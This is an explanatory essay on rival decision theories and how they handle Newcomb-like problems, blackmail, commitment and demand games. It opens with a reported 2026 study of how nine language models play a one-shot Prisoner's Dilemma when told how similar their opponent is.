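AI agents may be the most realistic examples of players who reason alike, since many run on the same language model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models play a single Prisoner's Dilemma when told how similar they are to the other player. Mutual cooperation paid 2 points each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while the cooperator got nothing.

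Kundu and colleagues prompted each model to maximise its own points. They told it that the other agent had the same information and was independently trying to maximise its own points, and that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to the model's. The prompt defined this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and took ten responses from each model at each level.

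When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time. The similarity scores affected the models very differently:

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From no cooperation at 0% to full cooperation, which began somewhere between 60% and 80% |
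| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaked at 70% of the time when the score was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its moves at every score and cooperated slightly more as the score rose |

The models' written reasoning suggests that the cooperation was mostly self-interested. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was a common justification throughout, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of responses. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, and defected even at 100 percent similarity.

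The meaning of a given percentage score is unclear. Many responses treated it as the chance that the other agent would make the same choice. If the other agent defects in the remaining cases, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50 percent. A few responses assumed that the other agent does the opposite in those cases, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. So two agents who accept the same evidential reasoning can respond differently to the same score.

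Kundu and colleagues proposed a formal model in which an agent who considers changing her strategy expects the other to make the same change with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise to carry on as before. In this model, too, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50 percent, given the original payoffs. When they added 3 points to what each player gains from the other's cooperation, producing the payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0 used throughout here, the threshold fell to 20 percent. With increases of this kind, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to how the language models played.

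These results don't show which decision theory is right. The experiment measured what the models chose, and a causal decision theorist can say that the six that came to cooperate were making a mistake that GPT 5.4 mini avoided. Kundu and colleagues note that their formal model requires accepting some evidential reasoning, and they don't expect to settle whether an ideal agent should reason that way. In the first experiments, the score was also just a number in a prompt. No one had compared the two agents to produce it, so there was no fact about the other player that the models could have been right to rely on.

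Some models cooperated when they had good reason not to. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when they were told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. In another test, five models were told where the score came from, and in two cases the source was a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses. An evidential reasoner should ignore such a score, because it is no evidence about what the other player will do. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated random scores as uninformative, and even so, when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

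Finally, Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores for the same five models and had them play one another. The models seldom agreed on very difficult exam questions, and when the scores were based on those answers, they averaged 1.02 points, barely more than if everyone had defected. They averaged 1.73 with scores based on moral questions and 1.71 with scores based on a personality test. Scores based on questions about Newcomb-like problems led to an average of only 1.43, even though those questions seem more relevant to how someone will play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

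The models also rated how similar they were to one another after reading each other's answers and reasoning. These ratings were often higher than the scores based on rates of agreement, and the average for the exam questions rose from 1.02 to 1.62. But GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score, so a model that cooperated with it because of a high score got 0, while GPT 5.4 mini got 3.

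## Committing in advance and choosing when the time comes

A causal reasoner who submits a program to play for him will choose one that can cooperate. If he has to make the move himself, after his opponent has read him, he defects. He seems to favour one thing when he considers what to be and another when he considers what to do. To see whether that is a fault, we need to separate four things that people call rational:

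- An *act* is a single choice, such as taking both boxes now.
- A *disposition* is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, such as being a person who takes one box.
- A *binding commitment* is an earlier act that removes a later option or makes it too expensive. You might sign a contract that forfeits your savings if you take both boxes.
- *Adopting a theory* means coming to accept it as the right account of how to choose. This may change your dispositions, but you can also have a disposition without believing that it is rational to act on it.

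Suppose a causal reasoner learns on Monday that Newcomb's predictor will examine him on Tuesday and offer him the boxes on Wednesday. If he makes no binding commitment, he can expect $11,000. If he signs a contract that binds him to take only the closed box, he can expect $990,000, because the contract will cause the predictor to fill that box. He would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract. If he hears of the problem only on Wednesday, the same contract would lose him $1,000, and he would refuse it even if it were free. If he hears on Monday but can't bind himself, he will take both boxes on Wednesday even if he has resolved to take one, because he will compare the two acts again.

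He isn't contradicting himself, because signing the contract affects the prediction and taking one box on Wednesday doesn't. As the imaginary dialogue *Why one-box?* points out, a two-boxer can agree that the best theory to follow from now on is one on which you take one box whenever the prediction is still to come. But she can still hold that anyone facing the boxes today should take both.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

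Parfit described a case in which a selfish person needs to make a promise. Your car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver will take you home if she expects you to reward her when you arrive. You have no money with you, and you can't lie convincingly, because a blush or your tone of voice gives you away. You also never do what you believe will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying will be worse for you, so you know you won't pay. The driver can see this, and she leaves you there for the night.

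Deciding to pay would get you home, but Parfit argued that you can't decide to do something you know you won't do.

Suppose getting home tonight is worth $1,000 to you and the reward is $100. The driver judges correctly, with probability p, whether you would pay. If you would pay, you get a lift with probability p and gain $900 from it, for an average of $900p. If you wouldn't pay, you get a lift only if the driver misjudges you, for an average of $1,000(1 − p). Being someone who would pay is better if p is above about 0.53. At p = 0.9, the averages are $810 and $100.

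All of the benefit comes from the driver expecting you to pay. Paying only costs you $100, at a time when you already have what you wanted. Causal reasoners would gladly sign an enforceable debt in the desert, but without one they keep the money. Evidential reasoners also keep it, because paying is no longer evidence about whether they will get home. Logical reasoners pay, just as they leave the visible $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

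### The toxin puzzle

The driver wants the reward, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which nobody cares whether you perform the act. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. If you do, the money will reach your account tomorrow morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

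You can't win the million by planning to change your mind later, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and that drinking will then only make you ill, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe.

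In Kavka's story, the benefit comes from intending to drink, and drinking adds nothing to it. You remember Newcomb's problem and look for evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, but you find that nobody has received the offer before, or that past winners drank less often than past losers. An evidential reasoner therefore has no more reason to drink than a causal one.

The puzzle still works with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) replaces the scanner with a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of current ones at 70 to 80 percent. Suppose the detector is right 75 percent of the time and you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. You can expect $740,000 if you sincerely say that you will drink and then do so whether or not you get the money, compared with $250,000 if you say it insincerely.

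### Gauthier's step from dispositions to acts

Gauthier thought that you should drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines that you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, you would gladly put up with a bad night as well as the illness. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same million without the bad night. Many people agree that it would be rational to make up your mind to drink if you could, but deny that drinking would be rational. Gauthier objects that on their view a rational person has to outwit her own rationality.

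His main example, adapted from David Hume, concerns two farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's a week later, and you would both do better by harvesting together. She will help you if she expects you to help her in return. But you are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so you will have nothing to gain from returning her help. If you are also a poor liar, you will harvest alone. From such cases Gauthier argues as follows:

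1. A person who can sincerely give assurances and then honour them can expect a better life than one who always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on.
2. A way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves the person's aims, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it leads to.
3. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.
4. So it is rational to help your neighbour, even though by then it only costs you something.

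Line 1 is about what kind of person to be, and a causal reasoner can accept it. Lines 2 and 3 apply the verdict to the act. Gauthier defends them by denying a parallel between acts and beliefs. A belief can be useful and false, because its truth doesn't depend on how we came to hold it. Gauthier's critic thinks acts have a similarly independent standard, which is whether the act will make the agent's life go best from then on. A useful way of deliberating could then lead to irrational acts. Gauthier replies that acts have no such standard, and that we shouldn't accept an account on which rational deliberation defeats itself when another is available. Whether his own account is better depends on what else it requires us to call rational.

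### Parfit's cases of rational irrationality

Parfit thought it required too much. In his case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", named after the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot your children one by one unless you open your safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. Even if you open the safe, he may kill you all so that nobody can describe his car. You swallow a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and tell him that you love your children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on you, so he can only run. It was rational to take the drug, even though what you do under its influence is irrational.

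In another case, you share a desert island with a man who always carries out his threats and has a bomb that could destroy the island. He makes you his slave by threatening to set it off. You turn yourself into someone who visibly ignores threats, and he stops making them. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. You refuse, and he sets off the bomb. Parfit agreed that it had been rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, and even to make yourself believe that ignoring them is always rational, but he denied that it was rational to refuse the coconut.

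Parfit also objected to arguing that a theory is true because believing it is beneficial. Suppose the self-interest theory implies that you should believe a rival theory, on which it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for you. If the self-interest theory is true, the rival is false, because the two conflict, and if the self-interest theory is false, the fact that it implies you should believe the rival does not support the rival. Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory, and he thought a self-effacing theory could still be true.

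In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) follows Gauthier's replies through several versions of his view. Gauthier at first accepted that you should refuse to hand over the coconut. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only while you have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. That allows you to hand over the coconut, since acting on the disposition would get you killed. Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved your life some time ago, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring it did make your life go better, so on the revised view you should still refuse, even though you will die when rescuers are already there.

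Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for you. You would then give up the coconut. But you would also keep the $100 you promised the driver, since being trustworthy helps you in the desert and only costs you money at home. This version handles the coconut case but no longer supports keeping promises, which Gauthier wanted to defend.

Gauthier replied that the crazy acts in the robbery case were useful, because they convinced the robber, and so were rational on anyone's view. Parfit answered by supposing that the robber saw you take the drug and knows what it does, so nothing you do afterwards has any good effect. If you then burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them, Gauthier must still call this rational, since it results from a disposition that is good for you to have. For Parfit, the benefit comes from the disposition,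 and the acts are unwelcome side effects.

The coconut is the harder case for logical theories. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses a version of it against Yudkowsky's principle that a rational person never envies other people their "mere choices". Chappell thinks that Rachel would like to have Irene's disposition until the predictor fills the box and then take both boxes, so she doesn't envy Irene's choice at all. One reader replied that TDT and UDT are meant for problems where the world responds to what you would do and not to why you would do it. That excludes a demon who tortures anyone he finds rational, but not the man with the bomb, who responds to what you would do. If his lapses are rare enough, ignoring him is the best policy, and a logical reasoner will refuse the coconut, accepting the conclusion that Gauthier eventually gave up.

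### Assurances, threats and bad luck

By 1994 Gauthier thought it was usually irrational to carry out a threat that had failed. His test was to compare honouring a commitment with never having made it. Returning your neighbour's help leaves you better off than if you had given no assurance and harvested alone, but carrying out a failed threat leaves you worse off than if you had never made it.

The test has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrated with an example involving chance. If your neighbour helps you and you return the help, you have a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 and otherwise get 0. If she doesn't help, you get 5. An exchange of help is therefore worth 6.4 to you in advance. But if you are unlucky, returning her help leaves you with less than the 5 you would have had without giving the assurance, so under Gauthier's test you need not keep the assurance. Your neighbour gets 10 if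 she helps and you return the help, 0 if she helps and you don't, and 9 if she never helps you. An assurance that holds only when you are lucky is worth 8 to her, which is less than 9, so she works alone and you get 5.

Someone who follows the best policy chosen in advance can give an unconditional assurance, and will honour it even when she knows it will leave her with 0. Gauthier didn't go that far. He thought a general policy of making assurances or threats could justify some individual losses if the policy as a whole left people better off than having no such policy. But he denied that anyone could rationally carry out a threat that would bring utter disaster on herself. He admitted that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on those reasons looks best from every point in time.

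A person might avoid the conflict by changing what she wants. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, finds problems with Gauthier's 1984 and 1994 theories by Gauthier's own test. He proposes that it can be rational to treat something else as your aim when doing so advances your original aim. A hitchhiker who comes to care more about keeping her word than about $100 will pay the driver, even if she is a causal reasoner.

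### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Causal theorists can also blame the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne did so in 2004 when discussing a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. Each piece is worth its fraction of one unit of value to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her slightly better off. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking, say, only the first hundred pieces, which would give her nearly all of the apple and let her stay in Eden.

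Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this excuse the Binding Principle: if a theory has bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it. He shows that the principle would change the argument about who gets rich. An evidential reasoner who could bind herself would commit to one box before looking into the transparent boxes, and to the Yankees before hearing whether she will win her bet, so her losses in those cases would no longer count against EDT. But a causal reasoner may face a prediction made before he was born. Binding himself can't affect it, so he would still take both boxes, and his poverty would still count against CDT. In the Adversarial Offer, however, the buyer pays 20 cents on Monday because he can't commit himself to refusing the boxes on Tuesday, so under the principle that loss wouldn't count.

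Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem. A theory that leads people to disaster in one situation can't be defended by pointing out that they would have been fine in another. Omniscience would help them too, but we don't ignore a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

He accepts a weaker claim, that we can't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. This doesn't excuse CDT or EDT, because other theories do avoid these results. One is what he calls committal decision theory. Let a strategy s specify what to do in every decision problem, and let P₀ and u₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and values. In the evidential version, she finds the strategy that maximises

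C(s) = Σ P₀(w | s) × u₀(w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might be, and then does whatever that strategy prescribes for the problem in front of her. She doesn't need willpower, or an actual commitment made in the past. Eve would stop after finitely many pieces because that is what she would have bound herself to do.

Meacham concedes that such theories have odd results of their own. Under the evidential version, an agent should leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent problem, and an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she believes that she will drink once she is there. His argument shows that defenders of CDT and EDT can't excuse those theories' faults by pointing to the lack of binding, but not that the faults are worse than those of the alternatives.

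A causal theorist can also deny that a good plan has to consist of rational acts. In a case from Ahmed that Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a closed box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and the other box is visibly empty. After choosing, you must bet on whether she predicted you correctly. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25. On Schwarz's version of CDT, you take only the closed box and then bet that she was right. Taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong would have left you $50 better off, whatever she predicted. Schwarz replies that you don't control your later bet when you choose the boxes, so you should treat it like another person's choice. Similarly, the two players in a prisoner's dilemma could do better if both changed their moves, but neither can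 bring that about alone.

### Schwarz's objection to following the best policy

Like committal decision theory, UDT and FDT recommend the act that the best policy prescribes, whether or not anyone has committed to it. They go further than Meacham's causal version, which still recommends taking both boxes if the prediction was made before the agent was born. According to FDT, even that prediction depends on what the agent's decision procedure returns.

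Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this can require you to choose what you know to be the worse option. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay her $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never face such a demand again. Schwarz thinks it is obvious that you should pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid it.

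The demand of $1 makes the advice sound worse than it usually would be. Suppose exposure costs you R, the demand is for c, and the blackmailer approaches only people she expects to pay. If she is right with probability a, someone who would pay loses ac on average, and someone who would refuse loses (1 − a)R. Refusing is the better policy only if a is above R/(R + c). If exposure costs $100,000 and the demand is for $1, FDT recommends paying unless she is wrong in fewer than about one in 100,000 cases.

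A fairer test involves a blackmailer who predicts with 99 percent accuracy whether people would pay, and demands $10,000 only from those he expects to pay. People who would pay lose $9,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $1,000. But among those who receive the demand, payers lose $10,000 and refusers lose $100,000. Schwarz points out that FDT looks successful if we count how often people get into such situations, while CDT looks successful if we compare people who are already in the same one. He prefers the second measure but admits he can't prove it is the right one.

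One defender of FDT replied that the person receiving the demand may be only a hypothetical version of herself, whose response determines whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's reply describes how a blackmailer's prediction works, but it gives no reason for someone who knows she has received the demand to care about the cases in which she wouldn't have received it.

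In another of his examples, FDT conflicts with the advice to have the best disposition. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having them. But your disposition had no effect on your father, so an engineer designing you for a good life would not make you follow FDT. Causal reasoners in the same position don't have children and live better lives.

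Schwarz agrees that an engineer might sometimes be wise to build an agent who follows FDT. But for a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner who cares about other people. She would cooperate with her twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma if she cared as much about the twin's payoff as about her own, and she would refuse the blackmailer if she were proud enough.

### From what pays to what is rational

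An engineer choosing a design for an agent needs to know which other agents it will meet. Constrained maximisers do better than exploiters where people recognise one another well enough to meet Gauthier's condition, while Bob does better than Alice in Dai's anonymous population. In each case, a newcomer has a reason to acquire the more successful disposition, but we need a further premise to conclude that each act it produces is rational.

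Gauthier's premise is that an act is rational if it comes from a way of deliberating that serves the agent best. For a newcomer whose disposition doesn't affect anyone else's, this premise supports cooperating in the first population and defecting in the second. To defend Alice, a logical theorist therefore needs a different premise, on which Alice evaluates the procedure she shares with her neighbours and not just her own disposition. Her cooperation can then be rational even though Bob's disposition would have earned her more.

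Parfit would reject both premises, and each side can use his position to answer an argument the other favors. On his view, a causal reasoner who would pay to become a one-boxer needn't conclude that taking one box is rational, and a TDT user who would rewrite herself as a defector in Dai's game needn't conclude that TDT is mistaken.

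## Whether a rival's choice of theory should change what you do

If Bob's neighbours found out that he used CDT, they would stop cooperating with him. A causal reasoner living among them would have defected against him from the start, and might say that Bob's theory should make no difference to what anyone does. That could mean any of the following:

- One of your acts is better than the others whatever your rival does, so you don't need to know anything about him.
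- You need to know how likely he is to do each thing, but once you know that, the theory behind his choice adds nothing.
- You shouldn't let a rival gain by adopting a stubborn theory, because that gives people a reason to adopt one.

### When one act is better whatever the rival does

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gets you 1 more than cooperating, whichever move your rival makes. If his move has nothing to do with yours, you can defect without knowing whether he reasons causally, always cooperates or chooses at random.

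In many games, the best act depends on what the other player does. In Chicken, you should go straight if the other driver will swerve, and swerve if he won't. You therefore have to predict what he will do, and the decision theory he uses may be your best clue.

The argument is also disputed when the rival's move depends on yours. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose they cooperate only when they predict that it will. With the usual payoffs, the agent can expect 4.5 if it cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. A causal reasoner will answer that the programmers have already made their prediction, so defecting still gets the agent 1 more, whatever they predicted. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem.

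Both sides agree about a related case. Suppose someone copies a program so that it can play against its copy, and you can rewrite the original after the copying but before the game. You should make it defect, because rewriting the original doesn't change the copy, even though the two started out identical.

### When only the odds matter

Suppose a stranger is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so that cooperating is worth 2.5 to you and defecting is worth 3.5. These values are the same whether he is tossing a coin or following a theory you can't understand, because his theory is useful to you only as evidence about what he will do, and you already know the odds.

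This is right if the odds are the same whichever act you choose. Otherwise you need two probabilities. Let x be the chance that he cooperates if you cooperate, and y the chance that he cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is worth 5x and defecting is worth 1 + 5y, so cooperating is better when x exceeds y by more than 0.2. If you are equally likely to do either, all three of these rivals cooperate half the time overall:

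| Rival | x | y | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Matches you 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Exact copy of you | 100% | 0% | 5 | 1 |

An evidential reasoner can say that the rival's theory is irrelevant once she knows x and y. A causal reasoner also needs to know why x and y differ, because he ignores the difference unless his act causes it. A logical reasoner needs to know whether the difference comes from her own procedure.

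x and y can differ even if the rival doesn't share your theory, as Newcomb's predictor shows. The philosopher Spohn studied games in which each player's act depends on the other's, and suggested that such acts may have a common cause. On his view, a rational act is caused by the agent's state of mind when she decides.

A predictor's method can matter as well as her accuracy. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor in Newcomb's problem who simulates your thoughts. You might then be the simulation, in which case your choice causes the predictor to fill the closed box or leave it empty. Suppose a causal reasoner thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and wants the real person to get as much money as possible. She takes only the closed box, because the chance that she is the simulation makes this worth $500,000 on average to the real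 person, while taking the second box as well adds only $500 on average. But if she cares only about her own fate and expects the simulation to end soon after it decides, her choice matters to her only if she is real, so she takes both boxes.

In everyday life, a single set of odds may often be enough. Nate Soares has argued that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere, because our faces give away how we make decisions and others respond to that. DiGiovanni (2023) disagrees in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, arguing that by the time you seriously consider cheating someone, your face has already shown it, so going through with it tells you nothing more about how trustworthy you looked. Philosophers call this reply the *tickle defence*, and if it works, x and y are equal.

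DiGiovanni also doubts that following the same theory is enough to make x and y differ, since two people who accept the same ideal may describe the problem differently or notice different evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful. They say that a user of functional decision theory only has to judge how a particular prediction would change with her choice, and that people already do this fairly well.

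### A game of demands

To test the idea that you shouldn't reward stubbornness, we need a game in which stubbornness can pay. In the demand game, two players each name a share of 10. Each gets the share they named if the two add up to at most 10, and otherwise both get nothing. Jessica Taylor used this game to describe a population of agents who reproduce according to their payoffs, and *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* turned her example into a mock folk tale. Here is a version with three types:

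- Demanders always name 9.
- Yielders are causal reasoners. They recognise a demander when they meet one and name 1, since 1 is better than nothing. They name 5 to everyone else.
- Refusers name 5 to everyone.

| Your type | Against a demander | Against a yielder | Against a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demander | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Yielder | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuser | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Yielders are assumed to name 5 to one another. Causal reasoning alone doesn't require this, because 6 is the best reply to someone who will name 4.

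In a population of yielders, everyone gets 5, but a single demander who joins them gets 9. If demanders make up a share d of the population, they average 9(1 − d) and yielders average 5 − 4d. These averages are equal when d is 0.8, where both are 1.8. A lone refuser in this population gets 5 from yielders and nothing from demanders, so it averages 1.0. But in a population of refusers, the refusers get 5 from each other and a demander gets nothing. These numbers are only an illustration, and other payoffs or ways of matching people would change them.

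A population can keep demanders out even if some of its members are yielders rather than refusers. When demanders are very rare, their average payoff is 9 times the fraction of the population that yields, while everyone else gets about 5. Demanders therefore can't spread if yielders make up less than five ninths of the population.

The refusers don't benefit from protecting everyone else, though. A yielder gets everything that a refuser gets, plus 1 from each demander she meets. Every time a few demanders turn up, the yielders become slightly more common relative to the refusers, and if this happens enough times, there may be too few refusers to keep the demanders out.

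Refusing is still worse for the refusers if their choices are linked. If they all began yielding together, each would gain d in that round. So a logical reasoner who cares only about her own payoff, and takes the number of demanders as given, should yield.

The folk tale ran into the same difficulty. Its heroine, Funk-tunul, tells yielders that she will name 9, and they give way, but she gives way to demanders. In the balanced population she averages 2.6, compared with 1.8 for everyone else, and her descendants name 5 to one another. Her descendants were supposed to defy the demanders once they were numerous enough, but according to an author's note, the model didn't produce this result.

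A reader pointed out that a rival's choice of theory should change what the descendants do if they want a larger share of the population instead of the highest payoff. Suppose there are 10 percent descendants, 10 percent yielders and 80 percent demanders. If the descendants give way to the demanders, they average 2.2 and the demanders 1.8, so the descendants do 22 percent better. If they defy the demanders, they average 1.4 and the demanders 0.9. Each descendant is then worse off, but the descendants do 56 percent better than the demanders. The same reader thought that causal reasoners with this goal would also defy the demanders.

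The demanders' success also depends on others recognising them. If nobody could tell who was who, a causal reasoner would average 5(1 − d) by naming 5, where d is the demanders' share of the population, and exactly 1 by naming 1. She would therefore name 5 as long as d was below 80 percent, and a few demanders among causal reasoners would get nothing. Bob, by contrast, does well among TDT users only because they can't tell who he is.

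### Giving way some of the time

You can make stubbornness unprofitable without always refusing. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* explains Yudkowsky's strategy for the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the proposer offers you $4, you accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. If he offers you $1, you accept with a probability slightly below five ninths, and he again averages slightly less than $5.

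In the demand game, this means naming 1 to a demander slightly less than five ninths of the time and 5 otherwise. You average about 0.55 against him, and he averages slightly under 5. In the population with 80 percent demanders, you would average about 1.44, which is more than a refuser's 1.0 but less than a yielder's 1.8. If everyone else used this strategy, a demander would do slightly worse than the others.

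Repeated offers cause trouble because a proposer could start by offering you $1, which you accept about half the time, and offer an even split if you refuse. He would average about $7. You could protect yourself by refusing any later offer after a bad first one, but you would then lose good deals with people who had honestly changed their minds. You also need to know what the other person stands to gain and what counts as a fair split.

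### A rock that never swerves

The argument about the rock in Chicken came from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. Suppose a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve, and −100 if they crash. A user of any sensible theory swerves for the rock, so the rock gets 5. Two users of the same theory must do equally well, so they can average at most 2 each, which they achieve by tossing a coin to decide who swerves.

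An agent whose theory ruled out swerving for the rock would get −100, which is worse than swerving. Kosoy concluded that this kind of defeat is unavoidable and doesn't show that a theory is defective. The proof that no procedure is best in every field supports her conclusion.

Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so unlike an intelligent causal reasoner, it can't consider whether to adopt UDT. Rocks also do badly against each other, because they crash. If rocks make up a share x of the drivers, they average 5 − 105x and users of the ideal theory average 2 − 3x, so the rocks are ahead only while they make up less than about 3 percent of drivers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal reasoner is ahead of the TDT users as long as the TDT users keep cooperating.

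 Kosoy's argument shows that losing to a stubborn opponent isn't a fault in itself, but it gives Bob no reason to change his theory.

Kosoy also suggested how a causal reasoner might switch to her approach without losing anything. In her approach, agents first demand the best result they could hope for, then lower their demands until some group can guarantee its members' demands. Agents who lower their demands slowly get more from those who lower them quickly. In Dai's three-player game, a causal reasoner could therefore adopt a slow version and do no worse than before. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said he would be unsatisfied if the choice between versions were arbitrary.

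If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve. But if you swerve for every boulder, other people have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. One commenter on the strategy for giving in to threats observed that companies do something similar when they use customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate.

The strategy's defender answered that you should swerve for natural boulders, but not for ones that exist because somebody expected you to swerve. This is sensible if you can tell them apart, but it means you must know how your rival became stubborn before you can apply the rule against rewarding stubbornness. Bob is more like a natural boulder because his theory came from a random mutation, whereas a causal reasoner designed to exploit TDT users exists because somebody expected them to swerve.

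### When refusing a threat deters it

The same distinction applies to threats. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a researcher can perfectly predict a wealthy artificial agent by reading its program. She has a virus that would cost her and the agent at least $150 million each, and the agent can stop it only by paying her $100 million. Once the virus is released, a causal reasoner pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay, so she releases it against a causal reasoner but not against an agent that is sure to refuse.

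A causal reasoner who foresaw this would change himself into someone who refuses, if the researcher hadn't yet read his program. Suppose instead that she already has a copy of his original program, and that he can change himself before she decides. He reasons that she will base her prediction on the copy, which he can no longer affect. If the copy would pay, she will release the virus whatever he does now, and he will then be better off paying. He therefore leaves himself as he is, and might even pay up to $49 million to stop someone from making him refuse. A logical reasoner expects the copy to reach the same decision as she does, so she resolves to refuse, and the researcher leaves her alone.

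The earlier calculation for a blackmailer depended on how accurately he predicted people. More generally, the better policy depends on how much less often refusers receive threats than payers do. Suppose that for each threat, payers lose c and refusers lose R, because the threatener always carries out the threat. Refusing is then the better policy if refusers receive threats less than c/R times as often as payers. In the virus case, c/R is two thirds.

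A criminal might send the same demand to a million strangers and automatically carry out the threat against everyone who refuses. Your refusal alone won't stop him, but it could still be part of a useful policy if many victims reason as you do and he gives up when too few pay. If he neither predicts refusals nor responds to them, refusing only leaves you worse off.

Some demands look like threats but aren't. If you don't pay your mortgage, the bank will repossess your house for its own benefit, even if it has no hope of changing your behaviour, so ignoring its demand won't deter it.

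Causal reasoners can also have good reasons to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in encourages other people to extort you, whereas an ordinary bargain doesn't encourage anyone to harm you. But the threatener also has a reputation to consider, since people will take his next threat more seriously if he carries out this one.

A threatener can use the argument for refusing just as well as his target can. She wants to refuse whatever he does so that he has no reason to threaten her, while he wants to carry out his threats whatever she does so that she has no reason to refuse. Each is trying to make the other adapt. The fixed players who might punish whoever submits a causal reasoner are in the same position, and advice not to reward stubbornness doesn't settle which side should give way.

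### Racing to commit

If the other side will adapt to whatever you commit to, you have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect the target to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel gets 5 and the other gets −1.

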